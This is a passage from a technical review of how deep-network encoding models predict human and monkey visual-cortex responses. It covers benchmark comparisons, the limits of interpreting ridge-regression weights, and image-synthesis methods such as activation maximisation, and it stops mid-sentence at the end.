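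The single-chain network predicted held-out responses better than AlexNet in 80% of voxels on average, and the branched network did just as well. The two networks were nearly tied in V1 to V3, but the branched network predicted better in 68% of V4 voxels. The branched network had more parameters, and neither design had a clear advantage when St-Yves and colleagues gave them equal capacity.

They then looked for three kinds of hierarchy. The first is a difference in the number of processing steps. If V4 needs more steps than V1, the lower half of the layers should matter less for V4. In AlexNet and the single-chain network, the share of the prediction that only the lower half could provide fell from roughly 60% in V1 to roughly 30% in V4. In the branched network, that share was about 75% in V1 to V3 and over 90% in V4, so the model could predict V4 with no more steps than V1.

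The second kind is dependence of later areas on earlier ones. If V4's features build on V1's, a network that predicts V4 must also contain the features to predict V1, but not the other way round. To test this, St-Yves and colleagues froze the features for one area and fitted a new readout to another. They summarised the results in an index that is 1 for strict dependence and 0 for none. AlexNet scored 1.0, the single-chain network 0.9 and the branched network 0.3. When they applied the test to the measured brain responses, the index was 0.0, although noise makes that result hard to interpret.

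Only the third kind appeared in every model, with voxels drawing on a larger part of the image from V1 to V4. This may explain the other two. In a network whose layers form a single chain, later layers also combine information from a larger part of the image, so fitting tends to assign V4 voxels to later layers than V1 voxels, whatever features they represent. The match between the order of the layers and the order of the visual areas may therefore come from the network's structure, and it is weak evidence that the brain computes these features in the same order.

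St-Yves and colleagues do not claim that the visual areas work independently, and their branched network is wrong as a wiring diagram. Removing its V1 branch would leave the other three branches unaffected, whereas inactivating V1 in an animal greatly reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4. Such interventions provide the best evidence that the areas depend on one another. The two networks' prediction scores would not have shown this dependence.

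The architecture search produced networks with clear hierarchies, but this does not show that other designs predict worse. St-Yves and colleagues did not test areas beyond V4, and later areas may need more processing steps. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* extends the training to brain responses from later areas, with a separate network for each of the face, body, written-word and place areas.

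### Better vision systems and brain scores

For some years, networks that classified images more accurately also tended to predict the brain better. If that had continued, neuroscientists could have relied on computer vision to keep supplying better models. But Linsley and colleagues saw the trend stall or reverse on three benchmarks, two of which use recordings from monkey IT and one of which uses human judgements; none uses fMRI.

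Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks models. Its scores for inferior temporal (IT) cortex rose until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, at which point they explained around half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Networks more accurate than that scored lower. A second benchmark uses recordings from monkeys that looked at different places in natural images. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks from a public library on this benchmark. Of these, 111 classified images about as accurately as people, and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the monkey neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

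For the third benchmark, people marked the parts of a picture they considered most useful for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best network captured about half the variance in the human maps, and more accurate networks captured much less. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the newer networks rely on cues that people don't use, such as background textures. When they trained networks to use the parts people had marked, the match to monkey IT improved, so the decline is not inevitable with deep networks.

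Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, cover much more brain data. They tested over 600 networks on eight datasets, which include recordings from monkey neurons and human fMRI, EEG and MEG. (The last two measure the brain's electrical and magnetic activity from outside the head.) Many of the networks came from a collection that varies training images, size and computation systematically. Gokce and colleagues described how the score S changes with each of these by fitting the curve

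S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

Here X is the number of training images, the number of parameters or the amount of computation, and E, A, λ and α are constants estimated from the scores. As X grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the score approaches E.

Scores levelled off in all eight datasets. Adding training images helped more than adding parameters, and the benefit of extra parameters ran out sooner. Architecture mattered mostly when training images were scarce. In that case, a recurrent network modelled on the visual system did well, while vision transformers, which let every patch of the image exchange information with every other patch, did badly. With more images the gap closed, and some transformers overtook the recurrent network. This may help explain why comparisons of fully trained networks find so little effect of architecture.

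Gokce and colleagues found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a decline. The curve Gokce and colleagues fitted can only rise and flatten, so it could not have shown a decline. But networks left out of the fit, including larger ones trained on other tasks, also followed the curve, and more accurate networks still scored slightly higher on average. The choice of benchmark may explain much of the disagreement, because Linsley and colleagues concentrate on monkey IT and the visual cues people use, while Gokce and colleagues also include earlier areas and several kinds of human recording. Both results are evidence against the idea that better computer vision will keep producing better brain models, but the evidence for a decline is less general.

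More brain data still helped. Gokce and colleagues trained several networks further on brain responses, alternating with ImageNet to preserve their ability to classify images. Scores usually rose, even on datasets not used in this training, but by no more than about 0.01 to 0.02. For one small transformer, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

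Fitting the readout on more images produced the largest gains, with the score rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images. A readout that shared a component across people also helped, scoring 0.724 in NSD, compared with 0.693 for separate linear readouts.

### What similar scores leave open

Storrs and colleagues found that nine networks scored almost equally, and inferred that what the networks share matters more than how they differ. All nine pass the image through a deep chain of nonlinear filters, each covering a limited part of the image. Yet the branched network was no less accurate without a chain shared across V1 to V4. St-Yves and colleagues also point to earlier work in which very deep networks without recurrence predicted neural signals as well as recurrent ones, although the visual cortex has many recurrent connections. Including a mechanism that exists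 in the brain therefore does not always make a measurable difference to a network's score.

When very different networks get similar scores, the scores alone cannot identify which mechanism the brain uses. Similar scores also do not show that the networks work in the same way. The networks may share only the feature dimensions that matter for prediction, or the readout may turn different features into nearly the same predictions. With noisy data and few images, a real difference in prediction accuracy may also be too small to detect.

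In a talk in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* session (2025), Conwell and Bonner argued that researchers can still learn from such comparisons. They accepted that many kinds of network predict the ventral visual cortex about equally well, but said that other properties can distinguish the networks. They computed 21 geometric measures for more than 1,200 networks and tested which ones predicted a network's score on NSD. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio that roughly reflects how well separated categories of pictures are in a network's feature space, relative to the spread within each category. It predicted scores better than classification accuracy did, including in comparisons between networks trained with and without category labels.

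Earlier work had linked this ratio to learning new categories from a few examples. Conwell and Bonner take their result as support for the view that the ventral stream supplies a general-purpose set of features and does not itself do the recognising. A ranking of architectures would not have led to this hypothesis about the brain. But the ratio is a property of the networks, and networks with a high ratio may share another property that raises their scores. Measuring the same ratio in brain responses would test the hypothesis more directly.

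Controlled comparisons rule out more of these alternatives. If two networks differ only in their training images and one predicts better, the images made the difference. A tie is harder to interpret, because the readout may have hidden a real difference. Even a clear difference needs checking with more than one measure, since whether untrained networks had an advantage in V1 depended on the choice of normalisation. These comparisons also show only what helps a network predict the brain, not how the brain came to respond as it does. For example, training on a million labelled photographs improves the prediction of IT, although children don't learn to see that way. Researchers can also separate models that remain tied on everyday photographs by choosing or synthesising images for which the models predict different responses.

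## Why a model that predicts well is hard to interpret

A fitted encoding model is hard to interpret even though a researcher can look up every feature and every weight for every voxel. *A Convolutional Neural Network Interpretable Framework for Human Ventral Visual Pathway Representation* notes that most people treat such networks as black boxes. The features have no names, they often outnumber the images, and they correlate with one another within and between layers. Even with unlimited images, a good prediction would not reveal which axes of the feature space matter to the brain. Each voxel also pools the activity of many neurons.

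### Unnamed features, and more features than images

Unlike a weight on a label such as "vehicle", a weight of 0.3 on the 1,207th unit of a layer is hard to interpret until someone works out what that unit responds to.

Xue and colleagues tried to name what each voxel responds to. They fitted feature-weighted receptive field models to data from four people in NSD. For each voxel, they summed the network's feature maps, using the voxel's weights, to map the parts of a photograph that raise the predicted response. They then measured how well the strongest parts of this map overlapped with regions that a second network had labelled with concepts such as "person". The method gives each voxel the best match from a fixed list of concepts, so if a voxel responds to something that is not on the list but usually appears alongside people, the method may still label it "person".

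Naming every unit would not settle which units matter, because many different weight vectors can fit the data when features outnumber images. The one that ridge regression picks is always a weighted sum of the feature vectors of the fitting images:

w = ω₁f(x₁) + ω₂f(x₂) + … + ω_n f(x_n)

Having fewer images than features limits what the weights can show about a voxel. One of the networks that Nakamura and colleagues used has 3,840 features, and they had 309 images for each fit. The weight vector can therefore vary along at most 309 dimensions. Ridge regression sets its components along the other 3,531 or more dimensions to zero, whatever the voxel responds to. These zeros come from the choice of images and are not evidence about the voxel.

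### Correlated features

To see how correlated features can mislead, take two features, A and B, each with mean zero and variance one, that correlate at 0.95 across images. A voxel's response is exactly equal to A, so the true weights are 1 for A and 0 for B. Suppose that there are plenty of images and that the ridge penalty λ is 0.2 per image. Ridge regression then minimises the mean squared error plus 0.2(w_A² + w_B²), and the best weights satisfy two equations:

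1.2 w_A + 0.95 w_B = 1

0.95 w_A + 1.2 w_B = 0.95

The solution is w_A ≈ 0.55 and w_B ≈ 0.35. Feature B has no effect on the voxel, but anyone reading these weights would conclude that the voxel responds to B nearly two-thirds as strongly as to A. The predictions still correlate with the true responses at 0.99, and R² is 0.98.

The penalty causes the split. It squares the weights, so two weights of 0.5 are penalized half as much as a single weight of 1. Sharing the weight between A and B hardly changes the prediction, because they nearly always rise and fall together.

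The sum of the two features, A + B, accounts for about 97.5% of the voxel's response variance, and the difference, A − B, accounts for only 2.5%. Ridge regression keeps 91% of the true weight on the sum but only 20% of the true weight on the difference. The difference contributes almost nothing to the prediction score, but it is the only evidence of which feature drives the voxel.

Removing the penalty would give the correct weights in this example, but only because the responses have no noise. With noisy responses, the correlation between A and B makes the standard error of each weight about 3.2 times as large as it would be for uncorrelated features. Testing the model on new images in which A and B vary independently would help more. The fitted model's predictions would correlate with the voxel's responses at only 0.84 on those images, because the model would predict a response to images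 with B alone and the voxel would not give one.

A feature's weight in an encoding model doesn't reliably show whether the feature drives a voxel's response. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a voxel that responds only to faces. A set of non-face labels might still predict its response if together they capture the settings in which faces tend to appear. Conversely, a feature that drives a voxel can get a weight near zero because other features account for the same responses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore suggest interpreting only a model's accuracy, and comparing it with that of other models, instead of interpreting the weights.

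Fitting rival explanations in the same model can also help with interpretation. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, describe an earlier study from their laboratory in which features for the objects and actions in a film significantly predicted activity in low-level visual areas. Objects and actions correlate with patterns of motion on the screen, so this result does not by itself show that those areas represent meaning. When the researchers fitted both sets of features with banded ridge regression, which gives each set its own penalty, the model effectively dropped the object and action features in low-level areas and the motion features in areas that respond to meaning. This method only works if researchers have thought of the rival explanation and included it in the model.

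### Choosing one layer for each voxel

Many studies, including Güçlü and van Gerven's, assign each voxel to the layer that predicts it best and colour a map of the cortex by layer. Dupré la Tour, Lu and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Finer Mapping of Convolutional Neural Network Layers to the Visual Cortex* that such a map is not robust, because consecutive layers correlate strongly and predict almost equally well. If layer 3 scores 0.41 in a voxel and layer 4 scores 0.40, a slightly different set of images could reverse the order and change the voxel's colour, even though the fit had barely changed.

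They instead fitted all the layers at once with banded ridge regression, which predicted responses more accurately and gave a finer map. The 2022 paper by Dupré la Tour and colleagues explains the analysis in more detail. The data came from one person who watched short film clips, with 73,211 voxels, 3,600 time points for fitting and 270 for testing. The features came from seven layers of AlexNet.

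To find out how much each layer contributes, they split the prediction ŷ into seven parts, one per layer. If ŷ_j(t) is layer j's part at time t, and y(t) is the measured response with its mean removed, layer j's share of the explained variance is

R²_j = Σ_t ŷ_j(t) [2y(t) − ŷ(t)] / Σ_t y(t)²

The seven shares add up to the R² of the whole model. An older method, variance partitioning, separates the variance each layer explains alone from the variance it shares with each combination of other layers, but for seven layers it produces 127 numbers per voxel.

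Dupré la Tour and colleagues then set any negative shares to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and used them as weights to average the layer numbers. If layer 3 contributes 60% of a voxel's prediction and layer 4 contributes 40%, the voxel gets the value 3.4. Small changes in the data then shift this value slightly instead of making it jump from one layer to another.

The resulting map still showed a gradient across the cortex, and the gradient was smoother. Ridge regression with a single penalty for all layers spread the prediction over all seven, which pulled every voxel towards the middle of the scale. Banded ridge regression concentrated the prediction on a few layers and reduced this bias.

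The average is also ambiguous, since a value of 3.5 could come from layers 3 and 4 or from layers 1 and 6. The joint model removes much of the instability, but it cannot separate layers that the data do not distinguish. When two sets of features are identical, for example, the split between them in banded ridge regression may depend on details such as the starting values of the fit.

The best layer also depends on what counts as a match. In a talk abstract on World Wide's *convolutional neural network* page, researchers propose a stricter test than shared variance. They replace a layer's activity with activity derived from the brain and check whether the network can still recognise the object. In three datasets, including human fMRI and macaque neuron recordings, every area of the ventral stream corresponded best to later layers. An early layer may thus share the most variance with an area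 even though a later layer makes better use of the area's activity to recognise objects.

### Rotating the feature space

Even if no two features correlate and there are more than enough images, the choice of axes for the feature space leaves another ambiguity. A rotation replaces the features with the same number of new ones, each a weighted mixture of the old, and preserves all distances and angles between images.

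Let F be the table of features, with one row per fitting image, and r the voxel's responses to those images, all with their means removed. The ridge prediction for a new image x is

prediction = f(x)ᵀFᵀ(FFᵀ + λI)⁻¹r

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and I is the identity matrix. A rotation matrix U has the property UᵀU = I. Rotating the feature space turns f(x) into U f(x) and F into FUᵀ. In the formula, f(x)ᵀFᵀ then becomes f(x)ᵀUᵀUFᵀ, which is f(x)ᵀFᵀ again, and FFᵀ stays the same in the same way. So every prediction is unchanged. The weight vector does change, from w to Uw.

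In the two-feature example, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces A and B with (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. Ridge regression then gives weights of 0.64 and 0.14 instead of 0.55 and 0.35, but the prediction for every image is identical. The voxel seems to respond to two separate features under the original weights, but mainly to what they have in common under the new ones. The prediction score cannot distinguish between these interpretations because it is the same for both.

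*Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory* (2019) proves that rotating the features does not change ridge regression's predictions, and adds that this does not extend to rescaling. Measuring one feature in different units changes the predictions because it changes how heavily the penalty falls on that feature. Standardising the features before a rotation can therefore give different predictions from standardising them afterwards. But this does not make the original axes special, since rotating the standardised features leaves the predictions unchanged.

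A more flexible readout may not help. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) calls a learning algorithm rotation invariant if its predictions stay the same when the same rotation is applied to the fitting data and the new inputs. It cites a proof that this also holds for many neural networks trained by gradient descent, provided that their first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. If a small network of this kind predicted the voxel's response from the features, its predictions would be just as unaffected by the choice of axes.

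Kriegeskorte and Douglas, crediting Diedrichsen, use the term "feature fallacy" for treating a model's successful prediction as evidence for its particular features. They point out that the ridge penalty narrows the range of equivalent feature sets but still leaves infinitely many. For example, two correlated features of equal size can make the same predictions as two uncorrelated features of unequal size. A and B are related to their rotated versions in this way.

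Other common measures have the same limitation. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) explains that RSA and several related measures ignore rotations, and that measures based on linear regression ignore an even wider class of changes. The paper shows the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer beside a randomly rotated version, in which each filter is a mixture of all 64 originals. A ridge regression on the filters' raw outputs would predict equally well from either set, even though only the original set consists of recognisable edge and colour detectors.

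A network's computation can depend heavily on its axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) examines whether networks have a privileged basis, meaning that individual units carry significant information of their own. A two-layer network without nonlinear functions has none, because rotating the first layer's outputs and undoing the rotation in the second layer gives the same result. A function that sets each unit's negative values to zero prevents this because it acts along the units' own axes. But even though a network's units may be special within the network, a high ridge score cannot show whether they, or any other set of axes, match the brain. Testing for such a match requires a measure that compares individual axes, such as the one Khosla and Williams propose.

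### The same error by different routes

The ridge formula uses the features of the fitting images only through FFᵀ, a table of how similar the images are to one another. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) used this table in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* to trace a model's prediction error to the principal components of its features.

Two quantities describe each component i. One is its variance across images, sᵢ. The other is Wᵢ, the share of the variance in the neural responses that follows that component from image to image. With n fitting images, the expected error, as a share of the response variance, is

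E(n) = Σᵢ Wᵢ Eᵢ(n)

Eᵢ(n) = κ² / [(1 − γ)(n sᵢ + κ)²]

The numbers κ and γ are the same for all components:

κ = λ + κ Σᵢ sᵢ / (n sᵢ + κ)

γ = Σᵢ n sᵢ² / (n sᵢ + κ)²

κ appears on both sides of its equation, so it has to be solved for numerically. Eᵢ is the fraction of the response variance along component i that the model still fails to predict. It equals 1 with no fitting images and falls as n grows, faster for components with a large variance. A network therefore predicts well from few images if most of the response variance lies along its largest components. In the two-feature example, the sum is by far the larger component, and its W is 0.975, compared with 0.025 for the difference.

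The formula also implies that the ranking of two networks can depend on how many images the experiment used. Small components hardly contribute to the prediction when there are few images, so a network that captures the response along many small components may predict better than another network only when there are more images.

To compare networks, Canatar and colleagues summarised the contributions to the error, eᵢ = Wᵢ Eᵢ(n), with two numbers:

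R = √(Σᵢ eᵢ²)

D = (Σᵢ eᵢ)² / Σᵢ eᵢ²

The total error is R√D, where D is roughly the number of components among which the error is spread. For a given total, R is larger when a few components account for most of the error. A network that fails badly on one aspect of the response can have the same total error as a network that fails slightly on a hundred. If a single component contributes an error of 0.4, then R is 0.4 and D is 1. If 100 components contribute 0.004 each, then R is 0.04 and D is 100, and the total is again 0.4.

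Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on features from 516 processing stages across 32 networks. The neural data were firing rates recorded in monkeys in response to 135 texture images for V1 and V2 and 3,200 object images for V4 and IT. The theory accounted for 97% of the differences in measured error between stages in V4 and IT, and for about 90% in V1 and V2. In all four areas, stages with similar errors varied in R and D.

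The clearest case involves adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to make it fail. In V2, V4 and IT, a ResNet-50 trained this way had about the same error as the standard version, but its error was concentrated on fewer components. In V1, the early stages of the adversarially trained network predicted better, and their components followed the neural responses more closely.

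The theory can also show why one network predicts better than another. A researcher can combine the component variances of one network with the W values of the other and calculate the resulting error. Canatar and colleagues did this for trained and untrained ResNet-50. In IT, the lower error after training came almost entirely from the W values. The component variances also differed greatly between the two versions, but swapping them barely changed the error. When they compared early and late stages within networks, the W values again mattered most in IT, but the component variances mattered most in V1. Measuring only how many dimensions a network's features occupy would not reveal these effects, and that number did not correlate well with prediction error in these data.

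The V1 and V2 results rest on responses to only 135 images, all of textures. The theory also assumes that the same image always evokes the same response. The networks varied less than Canatar and colleagues had expected, with R and D confined to a fairly narrow region, and they do not know whether this reflects the networks or a built-in link between the two measures. Still, adversarial training shows that models with equal scores can make different errors.

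### Which part of the brain's response a model recovers

Canatar and colleagues divided the error along axes of the network, whereas Nakamura and colleagues divided the brain's response, which makes it possible to compare a model directly with another person's brain. They analysed V1 to V4 using the 515 photographs that all eight people in NSD saw three times.

An area's response to an image is a pattern across its voxels, and some directions in this space of patterns contain mostly noise. To find the reproducible directions, the researchers split the repeated viewings at random into two halves, predicted each half from the other, and noted which directions the predictions covered. They did this 20 times and averaged the results, giving each direction u_j a weight ω_j that was larger the more consistently the direction recurred. The first three directions accounted for 89% of the total weight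 on average, so the reproducible part of the response has few dimensions.

Next they predicted the area's responses either from a network or from the same area in another person. The predicted patterns span a subspace of the area's response space. If the columns of Q are perpendicular axes of unit length for that subspace, the coverage of direction u_j is

c_j = ‖Qᵀu_j‖²

This is 1 if the direction lies wholly within the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The coverage of the first k directions is their weighted average:

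C_k = (ω₁c₁ + … + ω_k c_k) / (ω₁ + … + ω_k)

Other people's brains covered the leading direction almost completely, at 0.96 on average, and the first ten directions at 0.87. These scores provide a human benchmark for the networks.

Nakamura and colleagues compared four architectures, each with trained and with random weights. In 29 cases, prediction accuracy for an area barely distinguished the two versions of an architecture, differing by at most 0.01. The average difference in accuracy across these cases was 0.002, but coverage, averaged over k from 1 to 10, was 0.149 higher for the trained version. For comparison, when two people's brains predicted a third person's responses about equally well, their coverage differed by less than 0.035 in nine cases out of ten. The difference in coverage between the trained and random versions exceeded this margin in 23 of the 29 cases, and the trained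 version had the higher coverage in 21 of those.

A model's predictions can cover a direction and still get the responses along it wrong. Nakamura and colleagues also averaged the network's features over all positions in the image. Because V1 to V4 map the visual field in detail, features that keep their positions might give different profiles. They do not say what the directions represent, because the fitted subspaces can rotate among nearly equivalent solutions. Their method can show that a model misses part of the response, but finding out what that part encodes requires another experiment.

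### What a voxel averages away

Suppose that each neuron in a voxel responds to a weighted sum of the features, and that the scanner measures the plain average of all N neurons. If neuron m has the weight vector a_m, the voxel's weight vector is

w = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

With a fixed penalty, the ridge estimate for the voxel is the average of the estimates we would get by fitting each of its neurons separately. No amount of fMRI data for this voxel can recover the neurons' individual weight vectors from their average.

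This is why we cannot tell from equal weights for faces and hands whether the same neurons respond to both. Also, if a feature excites half of a voxel's neurons and suppresses the other half equally, the effects cancel out and the voxel's weight is zero, even though the feature affects every neuron.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that the fitted weights can partly reflect how a voxel averages the activity of its neurons. A large weight on a feature may mean that a few neurons in the voxel respond to it strongly or that many respond to it weakly.

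Electrode recordings in animals avoid most of this averaging, but not the other ambiguities. Canatar and colleagues used such recordings and still found networks that reached the same prediction error in different ways.

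## Finding what drives a single voxel

Rotating the features of a fitted model changes its weights but not its predictions. Researchers can therefore study the predictions instead of the weights, looking for images that the model predicts will raise or lower a voxel's response. These in silico experiments use the fitted model instead of a brain, so they are inexpensive and can cover millions of images. But the model may be wrong about the images that matter most, and many studies never test its predictions with new recordings.

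### Ranking photographs

Agrawal and colleagues ran 170,000 photographs through their fitted models and sorted them by each voxel's predicted response. For one V1 voxel, pictures full of fine texture came first and smooth blue ones came last. For a V4 voxel, the top pictures had an orange blob in the middle. The top pictures showed people and animals for a voxel in the extrastriate body area (EBA), and scenes for one in the parahippocampal place area (PPA).

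These rankings are consistent with earlier findings about the same areas, but they are only predictions, because nobody showed the top pictures to the two participants in the scanner. When the top pictures all have an orange blob in the middle, the ranking also doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or the position drives the voxel's response.

Agrawal and colleagues also looked for subdivisions within the EBA. They reduced each voxel's 4,096 weights to about 100 principal components, then used k-means clustering to group voxels whose weight vectors lay close together. Rotating the features preserves the distances between weight vectors, so the groups do not depend on the choice of axes. When they repeated the analysis 100 times on resampled data, dividing the voxels into two groups gave consistent results, but dividing them into three did not. The top-ranked pictures for one group showed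 bodies in motion, often several people together, and those for the other showed single people. The groups occupied corresponding places in both participants' brains.

They checked this division against measured responses. For each group, they averaged the voxels' weights into one model, then used each model to predict the responses of both groups. The table gives the share of variance explained.

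| Agrawal and colleagues, EBA | Model of group 1 | Model of group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1, voxels in group 1 | 24.9% | 19.3% |
| Person 1, voxels in group 2 | 11.5% | 26.2% |
| Person 2, voxels in group 1 | 27.3% | 16.2% |
| Person 2, voxels in group 2 | 14.2% | 23.0% |

Each model predicted its own group better, so the two groups respond differently. But if preferences changed gradually across the EBA, splitting it in half would give similar results, so the test doesn't establish two distinct kinds of voxel. The descriptions of what each group prefers are still based on predicted rankings.

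### Searching for counterexamples

A ranking can also test an established claim. If the fusiform face area (FFA) is selective for faces, no image without a face should drive it more than faces do. Experiments had tested only a tiny fraction of possible images, so they could have missed a counterexample. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) used fitted models to search for counterexamples in the FFA, the parahippocampal place area (PPA) and the extrastriate body area (EBA).

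They scanned four people for about ten hours each and showed them each of 185 images at least 20 times. Their main models predict the average response of a whole region, which is less noisy than that of a single voxel. For held-out images, the best models' predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the measured responses. The models also predicted differences within a category, such as between one face and another, with an average correlation of 0.56. Volunteers who sorted the images by how well each represented a face, body or scene predicted the responses less well than the model did (0.64 against 0.82).

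Ratan Murty and colleagues then screened nearly 3.5 million images and synthesised new ones. The images with the highest predicted responses were all clear examples of the expected category. This supports the claimed selectivity, but the search relied on predicted responses rather than measured ones. A model fitted to 185 images could easily predict a weak response to an unusual image that would in fact drive the region, and the search would then miss that exception.

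A region that is selective for a category may also do more than detect it. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained on brain responses to a set of photographs that excluded a region's preferred category. The networks still mostly predicted the strongest responses to that category. Faces may therefore drive the FFA through structure they share with other things, although this too is a result about models.

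### The images that drive a neuron least

The images ranked lowest for a neuron can be as informative as those ranked highest. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier analysis of single neurons in macaque V1 and V4, which used fitted models to rank 1.2 million photographs for each neuron. Many of these neurons fire steadily when the screen is blank, so an image can lower their activity as well as raise it. For such neurons, the least exciting images were about as similar to one another as the most exciting ones were. The analysis therefore describes each neuron by two features, one that excites it and one that suppresses it. The same pattern appeared in mouse visual cortex.

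The researchers could compare predictions with real responses only for the 75 or 150 test photographs that the monkeys had seen. Among these, the photograph with the highest predicted response usually evoked strong firing, and the one with the lowest usually reduced firing below its resting level. They used a second, separately trained model to check the extremes of the full ranking.

Features that excited one neuron often suppressed others in the same area. These opposite effects can cancel out in a voxel's average, so a voxel's ranking may be less informative than a neuron's.

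### Synthesising an image

Even millions of photographs may not include the image that would drive a voxel most. Activation maximisation instead creates an image by adjusting its pixels to increase the voxel's predicted response. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied this method to models of human fMRI responses to film clips. They took features from many layers of Inception V3, an image classifier, and reduced each layer's output to about 5,000 numbers, which gave about 78,000 features in all. They then used ridge regression to estimate how much weight each feature should have for each voxel.

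The search starts from an image of random noise. The network computes the image's features, and their weighted sum gives the predicted response, r̂(x) = w·f(x) + b. Backpropagation, a calculation normally used to train networks, then works out how much a small change to each pixel would raise r̂. In training, this calculation guides changes to the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

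new x = x + η∇r̂(x)

∇r̂(x) lists the effect of each pixel on the prediction, and η sets the step size. Shinkle and Lescroart repeated the process 2,500 times per image.

Without constraints, the search often produces fine, noise-like patterns that activate the network but do not resemble real objects or scenes. Shinkle and Lescroart therefore altered the image at random during the search, which favours patterns that still activate the network after small changes. They also adjusted the strengths of the waves that make up the image rather than its pixels directly.

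The images for single voxels matched what researchers already knew about the areas. Images for V2 voxels had high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field that each voxel represents. Images for face areas contained eyes and mouths, and images for scene areas contained streets and buildings. Images for some voxels just behind the PPA contained shapes like upright bodies, which would be a new finding. But Shinkle and Lescroart judged all these images by eye and did not show them to anyone in the scanner.

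Such a search can also magnify a model's mistakes. The voxel in the earlier example responds only to feature A, but its fitted weights are 0.55 for A and 0.35 for a correlated feature, B. A and B nearly always occur together in everyday photographs, so the top-ranked photographs would contain plenty of A and hardly reveal the mistake. Activation maximisation can separate the two features. For an image with B at 3 and A at 0, the model predicts a response of 1.05, but the true response is 0.

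Some models may be more prone to such mistakes than others. Khosla, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Ventral Visual Stream with Response-Optimized Neural Encoding Models*, trained networks on responses from NSD and compared them with ready-made classifiers. The networks trained on brain responses better predicted the same participants' responses to artificial images in four of the five areas. They suggest that the readout from ready-made features is partly specific to the photographs used to fit it. Activation maximisation usually relies on such a readout, and on images that look even less like those photographs.

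### Showing synthesised images to animals and people

The surest check is to show the image to a subject and record the brain's response. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this in 2019 with three macaques. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses their data, they used features from AlexNet to fit a model to each recording site in V4. They synthesised some images to drive one site as strongly as possible, and others to drive one site while keeping responses at the others low. The monkeys saw each image between 31 and 51 times.

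The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes the measured responses in such experiments as matching the predicted firing rates. Researchers have since run similar tests in mouse V1, including those in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. A strong response shows that the image contains something the neurons respond to, but much of the image may not affect them.

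Researchers studying people first used image generators to keep the pictures realistic. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* combined an encoding model with BigGAN, a network that generates pictures in the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The researchers generated 100 pictures per category, kept the categories whose average predicted response came closest to the target, and then adjusted the generator's random input to improve the pictures. The study reports that measured responses changed when people saw the optimised images. But BigGAN can generate only variations on its own categories, so if a region responds most strongly to something else, this search won't find it.

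Without using a generator, Shinkle and Lescroart synthesised images for five whole regions (V3, the lateral occipital area, FFA, EBA and the retrosplenial cortex, RSC) and showed them to people in the scanner. In each of the first two participants, four of the five regions each responded most to the images made for it. The difference was statistically significant in FFA, EBA and RSC for one person and only in FFA for the other. They then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed these images to four others. In this second group, V3, EBA and FFA responded significantly more to their own images than to the rest.

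These experiments show that the method can target a region, even in people whose data did not go into the model. However, they compared the images made for one region with images made for other regions. An image with eyes and a mouth should drive the FFA more than an image of a street, whatever its finer details. Comparing the synthesised images with ordinary photographs of faces would test whether those details matter, and so would showing people the images made for single voxels.

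### Starting from a photograph

Feature accentuation begins with a photograph instead of noise and asks what in that picture drives the response. Like activation maximisation, it changes the image to raise a predicted response, but it also penalises departures from the original. If g(x) is the activity in an earlier layer of the network and x₀ is the photograph, the search maximises something like

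r̂(x) − λ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖

The constant λ sets how closely the new image must resemble the photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes one set-up in which the target is a unit in a middle layer of a classifier and the penalty applies to an earlier layer. The original content stays recognisable, while the parts that matter to the target become more pronounced.

In *Interpreting distributed population codes with feature-accentuated visual encoding models*, Prince, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) applied the method to voxels from NSD. They chose everyday photographs of people in their surroundings, which moderately activate both face-selective and scene-selective voxels. Accentuating a photograph for the face voxels emphasised the people in it, and accentuating it for the scene voxels emphasised the surroundings. A ranking could not have shown this difference, because it gives each voxel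 a single number for the whole picture. Prince and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and report no new scans, so it shows which parts of a photograph matter to the model.

### Describing a voxel in words

A person viewing an accentuated image still has to name what has changed. Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, automated this step with a method called MINE. It finds the parts of a photograph that matter most to a voxel's prediction, describes them in words and tests the descriptions by editing photographs. They applied it to a model of 83,071 voxels in four people from NSD, after excluding the noisiest voxels. On average, the model explained 30% of the variance in a voxel's responses.

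The features come from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. LLaVA represents a photograph as 576 tokens. Each token is a list of 4,096 numbers that describes mainly one patch of the photograph. Researchers can translate these tokens into words because LLaVA processes them the same way it processes text.

Most encoding models multiply every feature by a fixed weight. In MINE, the weight of a token also depends on its content. Each voxel has a learned list of numbers q, called a query, and token i gets the weight

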